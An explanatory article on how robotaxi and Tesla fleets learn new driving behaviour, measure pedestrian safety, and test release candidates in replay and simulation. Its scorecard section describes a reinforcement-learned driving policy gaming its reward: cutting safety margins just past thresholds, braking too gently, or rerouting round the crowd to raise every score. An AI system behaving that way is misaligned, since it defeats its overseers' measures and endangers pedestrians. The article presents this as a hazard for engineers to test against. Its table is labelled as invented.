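# How self-driving fleets test newly learned driving behaviour before and after release

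## How a fleet learns a new behaviour and how often it changes

A self-driving car can steer, accelerate and brake without a human at the controls. Its hardware and software are called an automated driving system (ADS) if they do all the driving within set conditions and nobody expects a human to take over. A driver-assistance system also steers and brakes, but a human supervises it and remains responsible. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in a growing number of American cities. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and runs a driverless service called Robotaxi. Each company approves its system only for certain roads, speeds, weather and places, known as its operating conditions or, in the industry, its "operational design domain".

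The software in these fleets changes all the time. Suppose a robotaxi company wants its cars to drive better through crowds, such as those outside a stadium after a match. The current software either stops at the edge of the crowd and blocks the street for several minutes, or creeps forward and unsettles people. The company collects examples, retrains the software and eventually sends a new version to its cars.

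A new software version eventually reaches every car in the fleet, so a bad habit in it can turn up in every city the company serves, whereas a human driver's bad habit endangers the people near one car. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Six weeks later the company recalled its whole driverless fleet over two software faults, a total of 4,488 cars according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). By Waymo's count, its cars had driven over 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026.

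### The parts of a driving system

The traditional design divides driving into three parts. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a type. Prediction estimates what each object will do over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning then picks a path and a speed for the car. In a crowd, perception has to separate people who partly hide one another, prediction has to estimate whether a man holding a phone at the kerb will step out, and planning has to choose between waiting and moving slowly into a gap.

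Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, used to publish software notes that show this division. Its *December 2022 Software Release* lists a planning model called TSEL, a pedestrian prediction model called STA-Peds and an object detection model called PD, each with its own version number. In such a system, engineers can replace one model without changing the others.

Newer "end-to-end" designs train the whole chain, from camera images to the car's path, as one network. During training, an error in the final path corrects the layers that interpret the images as well as the layers that choose the path. Tesla moved its city driving to such a network with version 12. Tesla wrote that the network had replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code, in notes reproduced in *Version 2024.15.15* (2024) by Tessie, an independent service that tracks Tesla's software. An end-to-end network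 can use cues that a list of objects would leave out, such as the way a person's weight shifts before a step. But when the car swerves badly, it is harder for engineers to find out whether the network missed the pedestrian, misjudged her or chose a bad path. There is no sharp line between the designs, since engineers can train separate parts jointly, or add outputs to an end-to-end network that display the objects it has detected.

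### From a recorded drive to a new version

Most of the learning takes place in a data centre. The numbers inside a robotaxi's networks (the weights) stay fixed while it is on the road, so a car that handles a crowd badly on Saturday night will handle an identical crowd just as badly on Sunday. The car only records, and the company copies selected recordings to its servers. Engineers search them for more scenes like the ones it handled badly, such as those with over twenty people within thirty metres or a long stop that ended with a call to a remote assistant. They have to search because most driving is uneventful and a random sample would contain few crowds.

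People, or larger models, then label the recordings by marking each pedestrian in each frame. Training a model to predict movement requires less labelling, because the recording shows what happened next. Engineers can stop a recording when a woman pauses at the kerb, have the model forecast her next five seconds, and compare the forecast with what she did. They retrain the model on both new and old examples and check it on recordings they held back from training. Once they are satisfied, they freeze the weights and package the result as a release candidate, a fixed version of the driving software that they submit for approval.

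Waymo describes the effect on its cars "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet". There are small exceptions. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that a Tesla will save a driver's preference after the driver twice overrides its slowing for a particular speed camera. This changes a setting for one location and doesn't retrain the network. Companies have a good reason besides computing power to keep all other learning central. If each car adjusted its own weights, a fleet of 4,488 cars would soon be running 4,488 slightly different, untested versions of the software.

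Retraining mostly takes one of two forms. In imitation learning, engineers train the network to do what human drivers did. Each example pairs a situation *s* (the road, and the positions and speeds of everyone nearby) with the action *a* that a human took. Training makes the human's choices as probable as possible by adjusting the weights θ to minimise −Σ log π_θ(*a*|*s*), where π_θ(*a*|*s*) is the probability the network gives to action *a* in situation *s*. The method yields natural-looking driving, and examples are plentiful, although some show impatient driving. Its known weakness is drift. An error may put the car in a position that no human driver in the data was ever in, where the network has no example to copy. Suppose the network errs at one step in a thousand, and a passage through a crowd takes 200 steps (20 seconds at ten steps a second). If it recovers from each error at once,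 it gets 0.2 steps wrong per passage on average. If it never recovers from an error, the average rises to about 19 steps.

Reinforcement learning replaces the human example with a score. The network drives, nearly always in simulation, and receives a reward *r_t* at each step *t*, with points for progress, a heavy penalty for touching or nearly touching someone, and a lighter one for harsh braking. Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected total, E[Σ γ^t *r_t*], in which γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because the network experiences the consequences of its own errors, it gets practice at recovering from them. The difficulty is in designing the score and the simulated people. The network can learn to wait forever at the edge of a crowd if the penalty for delay is too small, or to push through if the simulated pedestrians always jump back. Engineers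 can also use imitation first and reinforcement afterwards. In its notes for FSD v14.3.7, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026), Tesla credits an upgrade of its reinforcement learning stage with improvements in "a wide variety of driving scenarios". Because such an upgrade affects many scenarios, testers cannot look only at the one that prompted it.

### Why a learned change is hard to confine

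Suppose retraining teaches the cars to pass smoothly through a stadium crowd. The same weights also control how the cars drive past bus stops, school gates and roadworks, so their behaviour there may change too. In hand-written code, an engineer could add a special case for crowds and leave every other line as it was, but a neural network has no separate part for crowds.

Training a network on crowd scenes can also change how it responds to other scenes. One step of training changes the weights by −η∇L(θ), where L is the error on crowd scenes, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest and η is a small step size. To a first approximation, the network's output *f* for some other scene *x* then changes by −η∇*f*(*x*)·∇L(θ). This is zero only when the two gradients are at right angles, and there is no reason to expect that when both scenes contain pedestrians near a kerb. The candidate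 may have learned to predict, correctly, that adults leaving a stadium will make way for a car advancing at walking pace. If it now predicts the same of children outside a school, it has become more dangerous there, and tests on stadium crowds will not reveal this.

A regression is a behaviour that was acceptable in the previous version and is worse in the new one. Engineers can make regressions less likely by keeping old examples in the training mixture, taking smaller steps, or freezing part of the system and retraining the rest. Freezing helps less than it seems to, because an unchanged planner will act differently once it receives different predictions. Waymo had this problem in 2025, when a change to its prediction software led some cars to drive on past stopped school buses, according to its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle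 safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In November 2026, a federal query was examining whether the fix had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

*Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tesla also uses FSD v15's new vision encoder in Robotaxi and in its humanoid robot, Optimus. The encoder turns camera images into an internal description of the scene.

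### Cruise's release notes, 2022 and 2023

Cruise left an unusually detailed record of its software versions, which were mostly dated roughly a month apart between January and September 2023. A federal recall notice, NHTSA (2023), lists versions dated 12 January and 9 February. Cruise's *February 2023 Software Release* (2023) was followed by its *April 2023 Release Notes* (2023), for a version dated 6 April. After that, Cruise used version dates as titles: *05.04.2023* (2023), *06.05.2023* (2023), *07.02* (2023), *07.31.2023 & 08.18.23* (2023) and *09.04.23* (2023).

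The gaps between releases from January to the end of July were 28, 56, 28, 32, 27 and 29 days. That looks like a four-week schedule, with one version in March that either was never released or had no published notes. Releases became more frequent in August, and the last two gaps were 18 and 17 days. The company updated its planning model more often than it announced releases, going from version 7 in December 2022 to version 21 in September 2023. Those fourteen steps came in a period with ten announced releases, so some versions probably never reached a driverless car on their own.

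Several of the notes concern pedestrians. In December 2022 Cruise claimed that prediction had become 4% to 12% more accurate for people near parked cars and people who appear at the last moment. Cruise's *January 2023 Software Release* (2023) lists a 20% improvement in detecting the motion of nearby pedestrians. By the summer, Cruise's claims were closer to the stadium problem but no longer included figures, which are harder to give for politeness than for prediction accuracy. The July version came with a video of "polite caution" in a dense scene of pedestrians and cyclists. In the next notes Cruise promised more caution when yielding at crosswalks, and in the September notes it promised more space for pedestrians.

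Even the percentages in Cruise's notes are weak evidence, because Cruise did not describe the tests behind them. Some of the notes said only that the percentages rested on "internal benchmarks and metrics". A 4% gain could mean that a model's forecasts went from 90% right to 94% right, or that its average error shrank from 50 centimetres to 48. Cruise also did not say how many scenes it had used, or what had become worse.

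One episode shows why that last omission can matter. The December notes listed an improvement of over 20% in how accurately the software represented the motion of trams and other articulated vehicles. The release of 12 January then introduced a fault in predicting how articulated vehicles move. According to Cruise's (2023) report to NHTSA, a driverless Cruise car ran into a San Francisco city bus on 23 March, ten weeks after that release, and the company had corrected every affected car by 25 March. The improvement and the fault may well have been in different pieces of software, but someone who read only the notes would have expected Cruise's cars to be getting better around articulated vehicles.

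The correction was a hotfix, which is a fix released ahead of the normal schedule, and its version number marked it as a patch to the February release. Cruise filed a recall covering 300 units on 4 April, after it had already fixed them all. In US law a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice and remedy of a safety defect, and the remedy may be a software update. Robotaxi companies own their cars and can update them remotely, so they often file the recall after making the fix. Waymo did this too, with a longer delay. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 units for a fault in versions older than its release of 7 November 2024, according to NHTSA (2025).

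Cruise's notes end in September 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that one of its cars hit a pedestrian that autumn after another vehicle threw the person into its path. The car then pulled over with the person underneath, and California revoked the company's driverless licence. The recall that followed covered 950 units (NHTSA, 2023).

### How often fleets change in 2025 and 2026

Waymo has written that its updates "come out like clockwork", without giving the interval. Its recall filing about school buses covers software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, the release of 5 November 2025. Those releases are eleven weeks apart, but they only mark where the fault begins and ends, and Waymo may have released other versions in between.

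According to the same filing, the August release did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September, so the date on a version can be several weeks earlier than its arrival on the road. Waymo treated the correction as urgent. A safety committee decided on 30 October to send it outside the normal schedule, the first cars received it on 5 November, and the last of 3,067 received it on 17 November, eighteen days after the decision. In June 2026, a fix for cars that entered freeway construction zones took from the 16th to the 29th to reach every driverless-capable vehicle, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo also changed its operations, with better advance information about planned construction and more help from remote staff. A fleet's behaviour can therefore change without retraining, which complicates before-and-after comparisons.

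Tesla's customers can see version numbers, so outsiders can date releases. FSD v14.3.3 appeared on 17 May 2026, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6* (2026), and v14.3.7 on 1 August. If Tesla released every number in between, a new version came out about every 19 days. The notes for the two versions open with the same items, word for word, so those items describe the 14.3 series, and an owner can't learn from them what changed between May and August.

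Tesla put v15 in its driverless Robotaxis before its customers' cars. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said in July 2026 that the Robotaxi fleet was already running early versions with about 40% of the planned improvements, according to IT之家's *特斯拉FSD v15早期版本已上路，Robotaxi车队率先搭载* (2026). He said the service had driven over 380,000 miles in total without a supervisor. The first customers received v15 on 21 November, and Tesla planned a wider release for December. The name "v15" therefore covers a series of builds spanning at least four months, and a test result for one build may not hold for the next.

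Tesla says that the new encoder reduces the rate of critical interventions 25-fold, but Nedelea points out that Tesla has not published the starting rate. Faisal cites an outside estimate of roughly 50,000 miles between critical interventions for v15, which would put the previous version at about 2,000. Three years earlier, Cruise also published percentages without the starting figures.

Extending these intervals to other companies would be guesswork, because their businesses differ. Zoox runs purpose-built robotaxis, Aurora runs driverless lorries on long-distance routes, Wayve supplies driving software to carmakers, and Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide operate large robotaxi services in China. A lorry operator with a few motorway routes has different reasons to change its software from a taxi company that opens a new city every few weeks, and it has different things to retest.

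The claim that self-driving fleets change "week on week" may well be accurate for work inside a company. Engineers can produce a new build every night and retrain a model every week, though most of what they produce never leaves the test servers. The versions that carry passengers without a driver seem to change more slowly. The dates suggest a new release every few weeks, a rollout that takes a week or two or longer, and hotfixes in between. Some of the cars may well receive new software in any given week, but even an urgent fix needs 12 or 13 days to reach the whole fleet, so nobody is replacing the software in every car each week.

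### The stages of a change

With only a few weeks per release, companies have little time for each check and run many of them in parallel. Two Waymo papers from 2020 describe most of the sequence. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* divides the company's testing into simulation, closed courses and public roads. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* adds a readiness review, an approval, and monitoring to see whether the cars meet the standards behind that approval. The stages for the crowd behaviour are listed below, and a failure at any of them sends the engineers back to an earlier one.

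1. The company decides what good driving through a crowd means and measures how the present version does.
2. Engineers select and label recordings of crowds, retrain the software and freeze a release candidate.
3. They run the candidate in simulation, on recorded drives and on invented ones, and look for regressions as well as for the intended gain.
4. They try it on closed courses and public roads, either with a human ready to take over or with the candidate computing its choices while the present version drives.
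5. Analysts work out whether the results are numerous enough to show that the candidate is better, and that it is no worse elsewhere.
6. A committee approves or rejects it; at Waymo, safety-relevant updates have to meet twelve acceptance criteria, which the company introduced in Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*.
7. The company sends the new version to a growing share of the fleet and watches how those cars behave.
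8. If a fault appears on the road, the company limits where the cars drive, returns to the old version or sends out a hotfix, and where the fault is a safety defect it files a recall.

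## Deciding what good driving through a crowd means

Before engineers can test whether a car drives well through a crowd, they have to define "well" in measurable terms. Suppose a robotaxi has to turn right at a junction beside a stadium just after a match. Its light is green, but the people crossing the side street also have a green signal, and they have priority. They keep coming for several minutes, and a few step off the kerb after their signal has changed. A good human driver would approach the crossing, stop short of it, wait until fewer people were crossing and then drive through slowly. Engineers need numbers for each part of that description, including how far from the crossing the car should stop and how few people should be crossing before it moves.

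### Why cautious software gets stuck

A planner that tries to keep clear of everyone may never move, because once the surroundings are complex enough, it judges every way forward to be unsafe. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described this as the "freezing robot" problem.

Uncertainty is part of the reason. Suppose the software predicts each person's movement separately, with a typical velocity error of about 0.5 metres per second in any direction. Four seconds ahead, the typical error in position is 2 metres, and the area that contains the person with 95% probability is nearly 10 metres across. Twenty such areas cover the whole crossing, and every path the car could take runs through several of them.

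Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that better prediction isn't enough to get a robot through a crowd. Even a robot that knew everyone's path exactly would find no gap between people walking shoulder to shoulder, and would stop or take a long way round. In one of Trautman's trials, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. The software didn't account for people's reactions. People in crowds routinely make room for one another, and most would have made room for the robot.

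Software that predicts each person's path separately multiplies the probabilities of those paths, p(f₁)·p(f₂)·…·p(fₙ), where fᵢ is the path of person i. Trautman also multiplied by the probability of the robot's own path and by a factor that is close to zero if any two paths come too near each other. In the most likely combinations, everyone, including the robot, then shifts a little.

Trautman tested the method over 488 runs in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. With nearly one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. But a small robot might only bruise the shin of someone who fails to step aside, while a car can kill them. A driving system can expect people to make room, but it must still be able to stop for those who don't, such as a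 child or someone walking backwards while filming.

### What pedestrians learn about a car that always yields

If people react to the car, they can also take advantage of it. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, modelled a crosswalk as a game of chicken, in which two players head for the same spot and the one who gives way loses. In a simple version, giving way delays a pedestrian by *d* seconds, and being hit is as bad as losing *C* seconds. If the car yields with probability *q*, a pedestrian who presses on expects to lose (1 − *q*)*C* seconds, so pressing on is better whenever 1 − *q* is smaller than *d*/*C*. For a wait of five seconds and a collision as bad as losing 100 million seconds (about three years), pressing on is better only if the chance that the car keeps going is below one in 20 million. Nobody can be that sure of a human driver, who may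 be drunk or looking at a phone. If a self-driving car always yields, 1 − *q* is zero and the pedestrian should always go.

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) concluded that pedestrians would be able to "behave with impunity", and imagined city centres where people cross wherever they like and cars barely move. As The Drive pointed out in *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*, this prediction depends, among other things, on people being able to tell which cars are automated. That was a serious objection when such cars were rare, but it is weaker now in San Francisco, where residents recognise a Waymo by the sensors on its roof.

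Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the game of chicken with a real vehicle. Its software chose between a slow and a fast speed twice a second. It became more likely to yield as a pedestrian came closer, but was never certain to. Twenty-seven people each crossed its path 20 times, and the pedestrian went first in 57% of the recorded conflicts. The model fitted people's choices best when it treated a "crash" as only as bad as a three-second delay.

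People don't really consider being run over only as bad as a three-second delay. The vehicle had a top speed of 0.2 metres per second, the participants had to take small steps, and a passenger could cut the power at any time. The passenger did so in three cases, and those participants said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger's reactions. Soni and Fox suggest that people were partly avoiding having their personal space invaded. The experiment is decent evidence that people bargain with a slow machine over who goes first, but it doesn't show how they would treat a robotaxi travelling at 15 kilometres an hour.

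A company could hardly defend a planned chance of hitting someone, however small. Its cars can instead creep forward to signal that they are about to go, but this also unsettles people. A fixed rule to always go or always stop fails. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026), a benchmark for negotiation in traffic, includes a junction where a car that always proceeds hits other drivers and a car that always stops causes a deadlock. In another scenario, a pedestrian lurches towards the road and then stops short.

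### Seven things to count

Collisions with pedestrians are too rare to guide the week-to-week work on a new version, so engineers count near misses and other warning signs, which researchers call surrogate safety measures. Three of them describe how close the car and a person came to each other.

Clearance is the smallest distance between the car's body and any person during the turn, that is, the minimum of *d_i*(*t*) over every person *i* and every moment *t*. It makes sense to count it only while the car is moving, because people choose to squeeze past stationary cars. Clearance also tends to be smaller in larger crowds, even if the car drives in the same way, because the smallest of sixty distances will usually be less than the smallest of six.

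Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. Suppose a woman walking at 1.4 metres per second is 2.8 metres from the car's path, and the car will be there when she arrives. TTC is then 2.8/1.4 = 2 seconds. Analysts calculate TTC at every moment and keep the lowest value. TTC is one of the most widely used measures of imminent risk, according to *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026). But it is undefined when the two are not on a collision course, so it misses a boy standing at the kerb who is about to run.

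Post-encroachment time (PET) requires no forecast. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) defines it as the interval between one road user leaving a point and the other arriving there. If the last pedestrian steps clear when the car is 1.6 metres away and moving at a steady 2 metres per second, PET is 1.6/2 = 0.8 seconds. A pedestrian who jumps back to the kerb never crosses the car's path, so that encounter has no PET, although TTC would catch it.

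These numbers also depend on sightlines. In *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports* (2026), a virtual reality experiment, shipping containers that blocked the view shortened post-encroachment time (PET) between pedestrians and automated vehicles. Two software versions should therefore be compared at crossings with similar sightlines. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) recommends adding measures of braking and of who would reach the conflict point first, because time to collision (TTC) and PET alone don't capture risk well when views are blocked.

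The other four measures are simpler to count and harder to interpret:

- Hard braking is the number of times the car slows more sharply than a threshold the company chooses, say 3 metres per second squared. Stopping from speed *v* within distance *d* takes a deceleration of *v*²/2*d*, so a car that stops from 18 kilometres an hour in 4 metres is just over that threshold. The cause may be a late detection or a correct response to somebody who ran out.
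- A failure to yield is a turn in which a person who had priority had to stop, slow down or step aside for the car. People in crowds also stop to wait for friends, so someone usually has to watch the recording.
- Time blocked is the number of seconds for which the car stands still while other traffic waits behind it. Some of that waiting is right, because the crossing really is full.
- Interventions by remote staff are the turns in which the car needed help from a person at a distance. The count falls if the software drives better, but also if engineers make it slower to ask.

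### The price of an extra second

Traffic engineers have a standard formula for how long a driver waits for a gap. If people pass at random at an average rate of λ per second and the car needs a gap of τ seconds, the average wait is (e^(λτ) − 1)/λ − τ. With one person passing each second on average, the average wait is 16 seconds for a three-second gap, 50 seconds for a four-second gap, 142 seconds for a five-second gap, and more than six and a half minutes for a six-second gap. Each extra second of margin roughly triples the wait. The formula assumes that nobody reacts to the car and that the signal never changes, so real waits are shorter, but it explains why a small increase in caution can make a slow car block traffic.

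Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of overcaution in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, through 50 simulated encounters with a pedestrian at a crosswalk, three times each. It hit nobody and passed the test. In 93% of the runs, though, it waited several seconds after the pedestrian had gone, which put its post-encroachment time (PET) in the range they class as conservative or worse. In six runs it set off less than a second behind the pedestrian, which they class as aggressive.

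Away from crosswalks, the same software hit crossing pedestrians 79% of the time. Because it was too timid in one place and dangerous in another, no single caution setting could have fixed both problems. Autoware is far behind commercial robotaxis (its simulated crash rate was about 1,000 times that of human drivers), so these figures don't show how a Waymo behaves. Passing such a test can mean little, because Liu and colleagues counted only collisions as failures. A car that frightened every pedestrian without hitting any would have passed.

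### Where the targets come from

A company that can measure PET still has to decide whether 0.8 seconds is acceptable. Traffic law is the natural place to start. California requires drivers to yield to people in a crosswalk, and it forbids pedestrians to step suddenly in front of a close vehicle or to delay traffic needlessly while in the crosswalk. These rules don't specify distances or times. They can also conflict, as Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, told the *Wall Street Journal* (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). A driver must not cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, but may have to do one or the other when a delivery van is parked in the lane. After a match, a police officer may wave traffic through a red light. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* lists junctions under manual control as one of the two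 problems behind Waymo's recall in November 2026.

The missing numbers come from data on human driving. Liu and colleagues used such data to grade the difficulty of their tests. For vehicles cutting in, they worked out how hard people brake from 11,701 examples in recorded traffic. A test counts as medium risk if the braking it requires falls within the hardest 10% that people showed, but not the hardest 1%. A company can set targets in the same way, for instance by requiring its cars to leave at least as much PET as nine out of ten human drivers at the same crossing. It can also use a reference driver model, a mathematical model of a competent human driver, as the standard in simulated conflicts.

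Data from human drivers includes their bad habits. Millard-Ball observed that pedestrians usually give way to cars, even when the pedestrians have priority, because they have more to lose in a collision. A self-driving car that matched human drivers' record at crosswalks would also benefit from intimidating pedestrians.

Experts can judge aspects of driving that metrics don't capture. A company might show clips to driving instructors and ask whether each turn was acceptable. It then needs to check that the instructors agree more often than they would by chance. Suppose two of them each approve 80% of the clips and give the same verdict on 80%. If they had judged at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, which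 is too low to base a release on.

The last method is to learn a score from people's preferences. Viewers see two clips of the same crossing and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a score *s* to each clip so that the probability of preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(*s_A* − *s_B*)). If A scores one point higher than B, about 73% of viewers should prefer A.

Researchers can also infer preferences from what people do instead of asking them, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Trautman's review of the field describes work that learned how taxi drivers make decisions from large numbers of their trips, and a model of how people and robots interact that its developers had tested with only one scripted pedestrian. Whether researchers ask or infer, the result depends on whose preferences the company collects, because a passenger who is late for a train will choose different clips from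 a father pushing a pram over the crossing.

### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo has already had to make this choice in public. Bindley reported in December 2025 that its cars in San Francisco, once known for letting everyone else go first, had begun to drive more like impatient humans. Ludwick confirmed that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Waymo made the change because passive cars disrupt traffic, and it could not have expanded in so busy a city otherwise. Bindley explained in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that the company denied any intention to make the cars bend the rules.

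The people Bindley interviewed disagreed in much the same way as the passenger and the father would. Jennifer Jeffries, a regular passenger, had stopped avoiding Waymos for trips downtown, although she found some of the gaps they took "really close". Marc Schreiber, who was walking through a crosswalk when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front, preferred the old behaviour. Police in nearby San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. In *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, Wilkins called the change "bizarre", since safety had been the main argument for the cars.

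Crash statistics don't settle the matter. Waymo told Bindley that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers, but that figure covers years of driving, including those when the cars drove timidly. An independent IIHS study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, found a crash rate 68% lower than humans' overall and 35% lower in San Francisco. According to Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, the study's data run from 2021 through 2024, so they end before the driving that Bindley's interviewees described.

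Crash rates also leave out encounters like Schreiber's, in which nobody was hurt. In *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, Maxwell (2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) asks what a car that is safer on an average road will do when conditions get unruly.

Waymo's reasoning is sound up to a point, since a car that waits for a six-second gap outside a stadium will block the street. Whether Waymo went too far depends on how much its cars reduced their safety margin around pedestrians, and Ludwick gave Bindley no figures for that. Comparing post-encroachment time (PET) at the same crossings before and after the change would be a good start.

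### An invented scorecard

The figures below are invented. They compare an old and a new version of a robotaxi's software across 1,000 turns each, at the same crossings and with similar crowds.

| Measure | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with clearance under 1 metre while moving | 30 | 24 | 20% better |
| Turns with TTC under 1.5 seconds | 40 | 30 | 25% better |
| Turns with PET under 1 second | 12 | 18 | 50% worse |
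| Turns with hard braking | 50 | 35 | 30% better |
| Failures to yield | 5 | 4 | 20% better |
| Average time blocked | 40 seconds | 22 seconds | 45% better |
| Turns needing remote staff | 60 | 30 | 50% better |

The new version sets off sooner behind the last person in a group, which saves time and calls for help, but six more people had a car start up right behind them, as Schreiber did. A manager who saw only the average of the seven changes, a 20% improvement, would approve it. That average weights the changes equally, so 30 fewer calls to remote staff cancel out those six encounters. It also gives great weight to tiny counts. One fewer failure to yield, which could easily be luck, adds almost three percentage points.

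The rise from 12 to 18 could also be luck, so engineers should watch the recordings. If two of the 12 old cases and nine of the 18 new ones involved children or people with walking sticks, the new version probably assumes slow walkers have cleared its path before they have. To avoid trading safety for progress, a company can set a limit for each safety measure and compare progress only among versions that meet every limit. Waymo, for example, has a separate release criterion for vulnerable road users (pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists).

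Setting limits still leaves an incentive to satisfy the measure and neglect its purpose. If engineers use the scorecard as the reward in reinforcement learning, the car will learn whatever behaviour raises the score. A penalty for PET under one second can produce a car that always sets off after 1.1 seconds, even behind a toddler who may turn round. A penalty for braking harder than 3 metres per second squared can lead the car to brake at 2.9 when it should brake at 6. The easiest way to improve every row at once is to drive round the stadium by another route, which may be sensible but doesn't make the car any better at driving through crowds.

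Engineers can make the same mistake without reinforcement learning, by picking the version with the best score. Suppose they try 50 candidates that are all equally good, and chance moves each score by about 2 points. The best of the 50 will then score about 4.5 points above average purely by luck. Liu and colleagues randomised their test by changing the surrounding traffic on every simulated lap, which makes it harder for software to score well by memorising scenes. To remove the lucky lead as well, engineers have to score the winner again on crossings that weren't used to choose it.

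## Testing the candidate in simulation

Once engineers have frozen a release candidate, they can simulate more pedestrian crossings outside stadiums in one night than the fleet meets in a season, without endangering anyone. How much they learn depends mainly on how the pedestrians are simulated. Pedestrians replayed from a recording move realistically but can't respond to the new software. Engineers can instead use a computer model of pedestrians who do respond, though perhaps not as a real crowd would.

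### Replaying a recorded drive

In log replay, engineers run the candidate on sensor data from a past drive, and the other road users move as they did in the recording. Suppose a car with the old software waited outside the stadium for 40 seconds last Saturday, then took 10 seconds to drive through. A server feeds the recorded camera, radar and lidar data to the candidate in the original order. Engineers can check the candidate's detections and predictions against the recording, as they did during training.

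The candidate's planned path is harder to check. Engineers can compute an open-loop score by keeping the car on its recorded path and counting how often the candidate's plan agrees with what the recorded car did. Such scores are easy to compute but can mislead badly. The stadium recording has 500 steps, at ten steps a second. A planner that only repeats what the car was doing a moment ago would be wrong for perhaps 10 of them, around the moment when the car sets off. It would score 98%, but it would never set off if it controlled a real car. A better planner that finds a safe gap two seconds before the recorded car did would disagree for 20 steps and score 96%.

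Alternatively, engineers can let the candidate move the simulated car. Suppose it creeps forward at 0.5 metres per second where the old software stood still. After four seconds, the simulated car is 2 metres ahead of the recorded one, but the camera images still show the scene from the recorded position, and people still follow their recorded paths. A woman who would have stepped round the bonnet walks straight through it, and the replay registers a collision that would not have happened on the road. Replay can also hide a danger. If a man stayed on the kerb last Saturday because the car was still rolling, he stays there in every replay. He might step out if the candidate stopped earlier, but the engineers never see how the candidate would respond.

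A replay becomes less valid gradually, but engineers can set a limit, for instance by ignoring everything after the simulated car is half a metre from its recorded position. In the stadium example, that leaves one second of usable replay. On an empty road, the replay may stay useful for much longer because nobody is close enough to react. Replay therefore works worst in crowds and for candidates that drive very differently from the old version.

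In some studies, it is acceptable for simulated road users not to react. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) replayed 38 near-crashes in which one car cut in front of another. The car in front always completed its recorded manoeuvre, whatever the simulated driver behind it did. This is tolerable because a driver who cuts in may not have looked behind. The same assumption is much worse for pedestrians outside a stadium, since someone who walks in front of a car usually watches it.

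### Simulated people who react

In closed-loop simulation, the car's actions change what happens next. At each step, the simulator generates sensor data for the car's current position, the candidate sets the steering and braking, and a model of the vehicle calculates where the car moves. Every simulated person then responds to the new situation.

A simulated pedestrian may follow a hand-written rule, such as stopping if a car will arrive within two seconds, or a model trained on recordings. A survey, *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), calls for simulated drivers that are both "interaction-aware" and "human-like". A model can easily be interaction-aware without being human-like. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) describes a test in which researchers trained a published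 model of human driving on each of 3,279 lane changes from real motorway traffic, then put it in the same situations. It crashed or left the road in 41.7% of them.

Crashes like these are easy to spot, but it is harder to notice when simulated people are too polite. Suppose a car has to get past ten people in turn, and each gives way with a probability of 95% in simulation but 80% in reality. All ten would give way in 60% of the simulated passages but only 11% of the real ones. A planner that depends on everyone making room would look good in the simulator but get stuck, or worse, at the stadium.

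Public benchmarks for simulated road users typically have a model continue a recorded scene many times, and score how well the range of continuations covers what really happened. The score is an average over many mostly ordinary scenes, so a model can score well and still simulate a packed crowd wrongly. The company also has few recordings of people responding to a driverless car that drives slowly in among them, because the old software stopped at the edge of the crowd. This is the response engineers most need to simulate. They can use examples from human-driven cars, but pedestrians may treat a robotaxi differently, as Millard-Ball predicts using the game of chicken.

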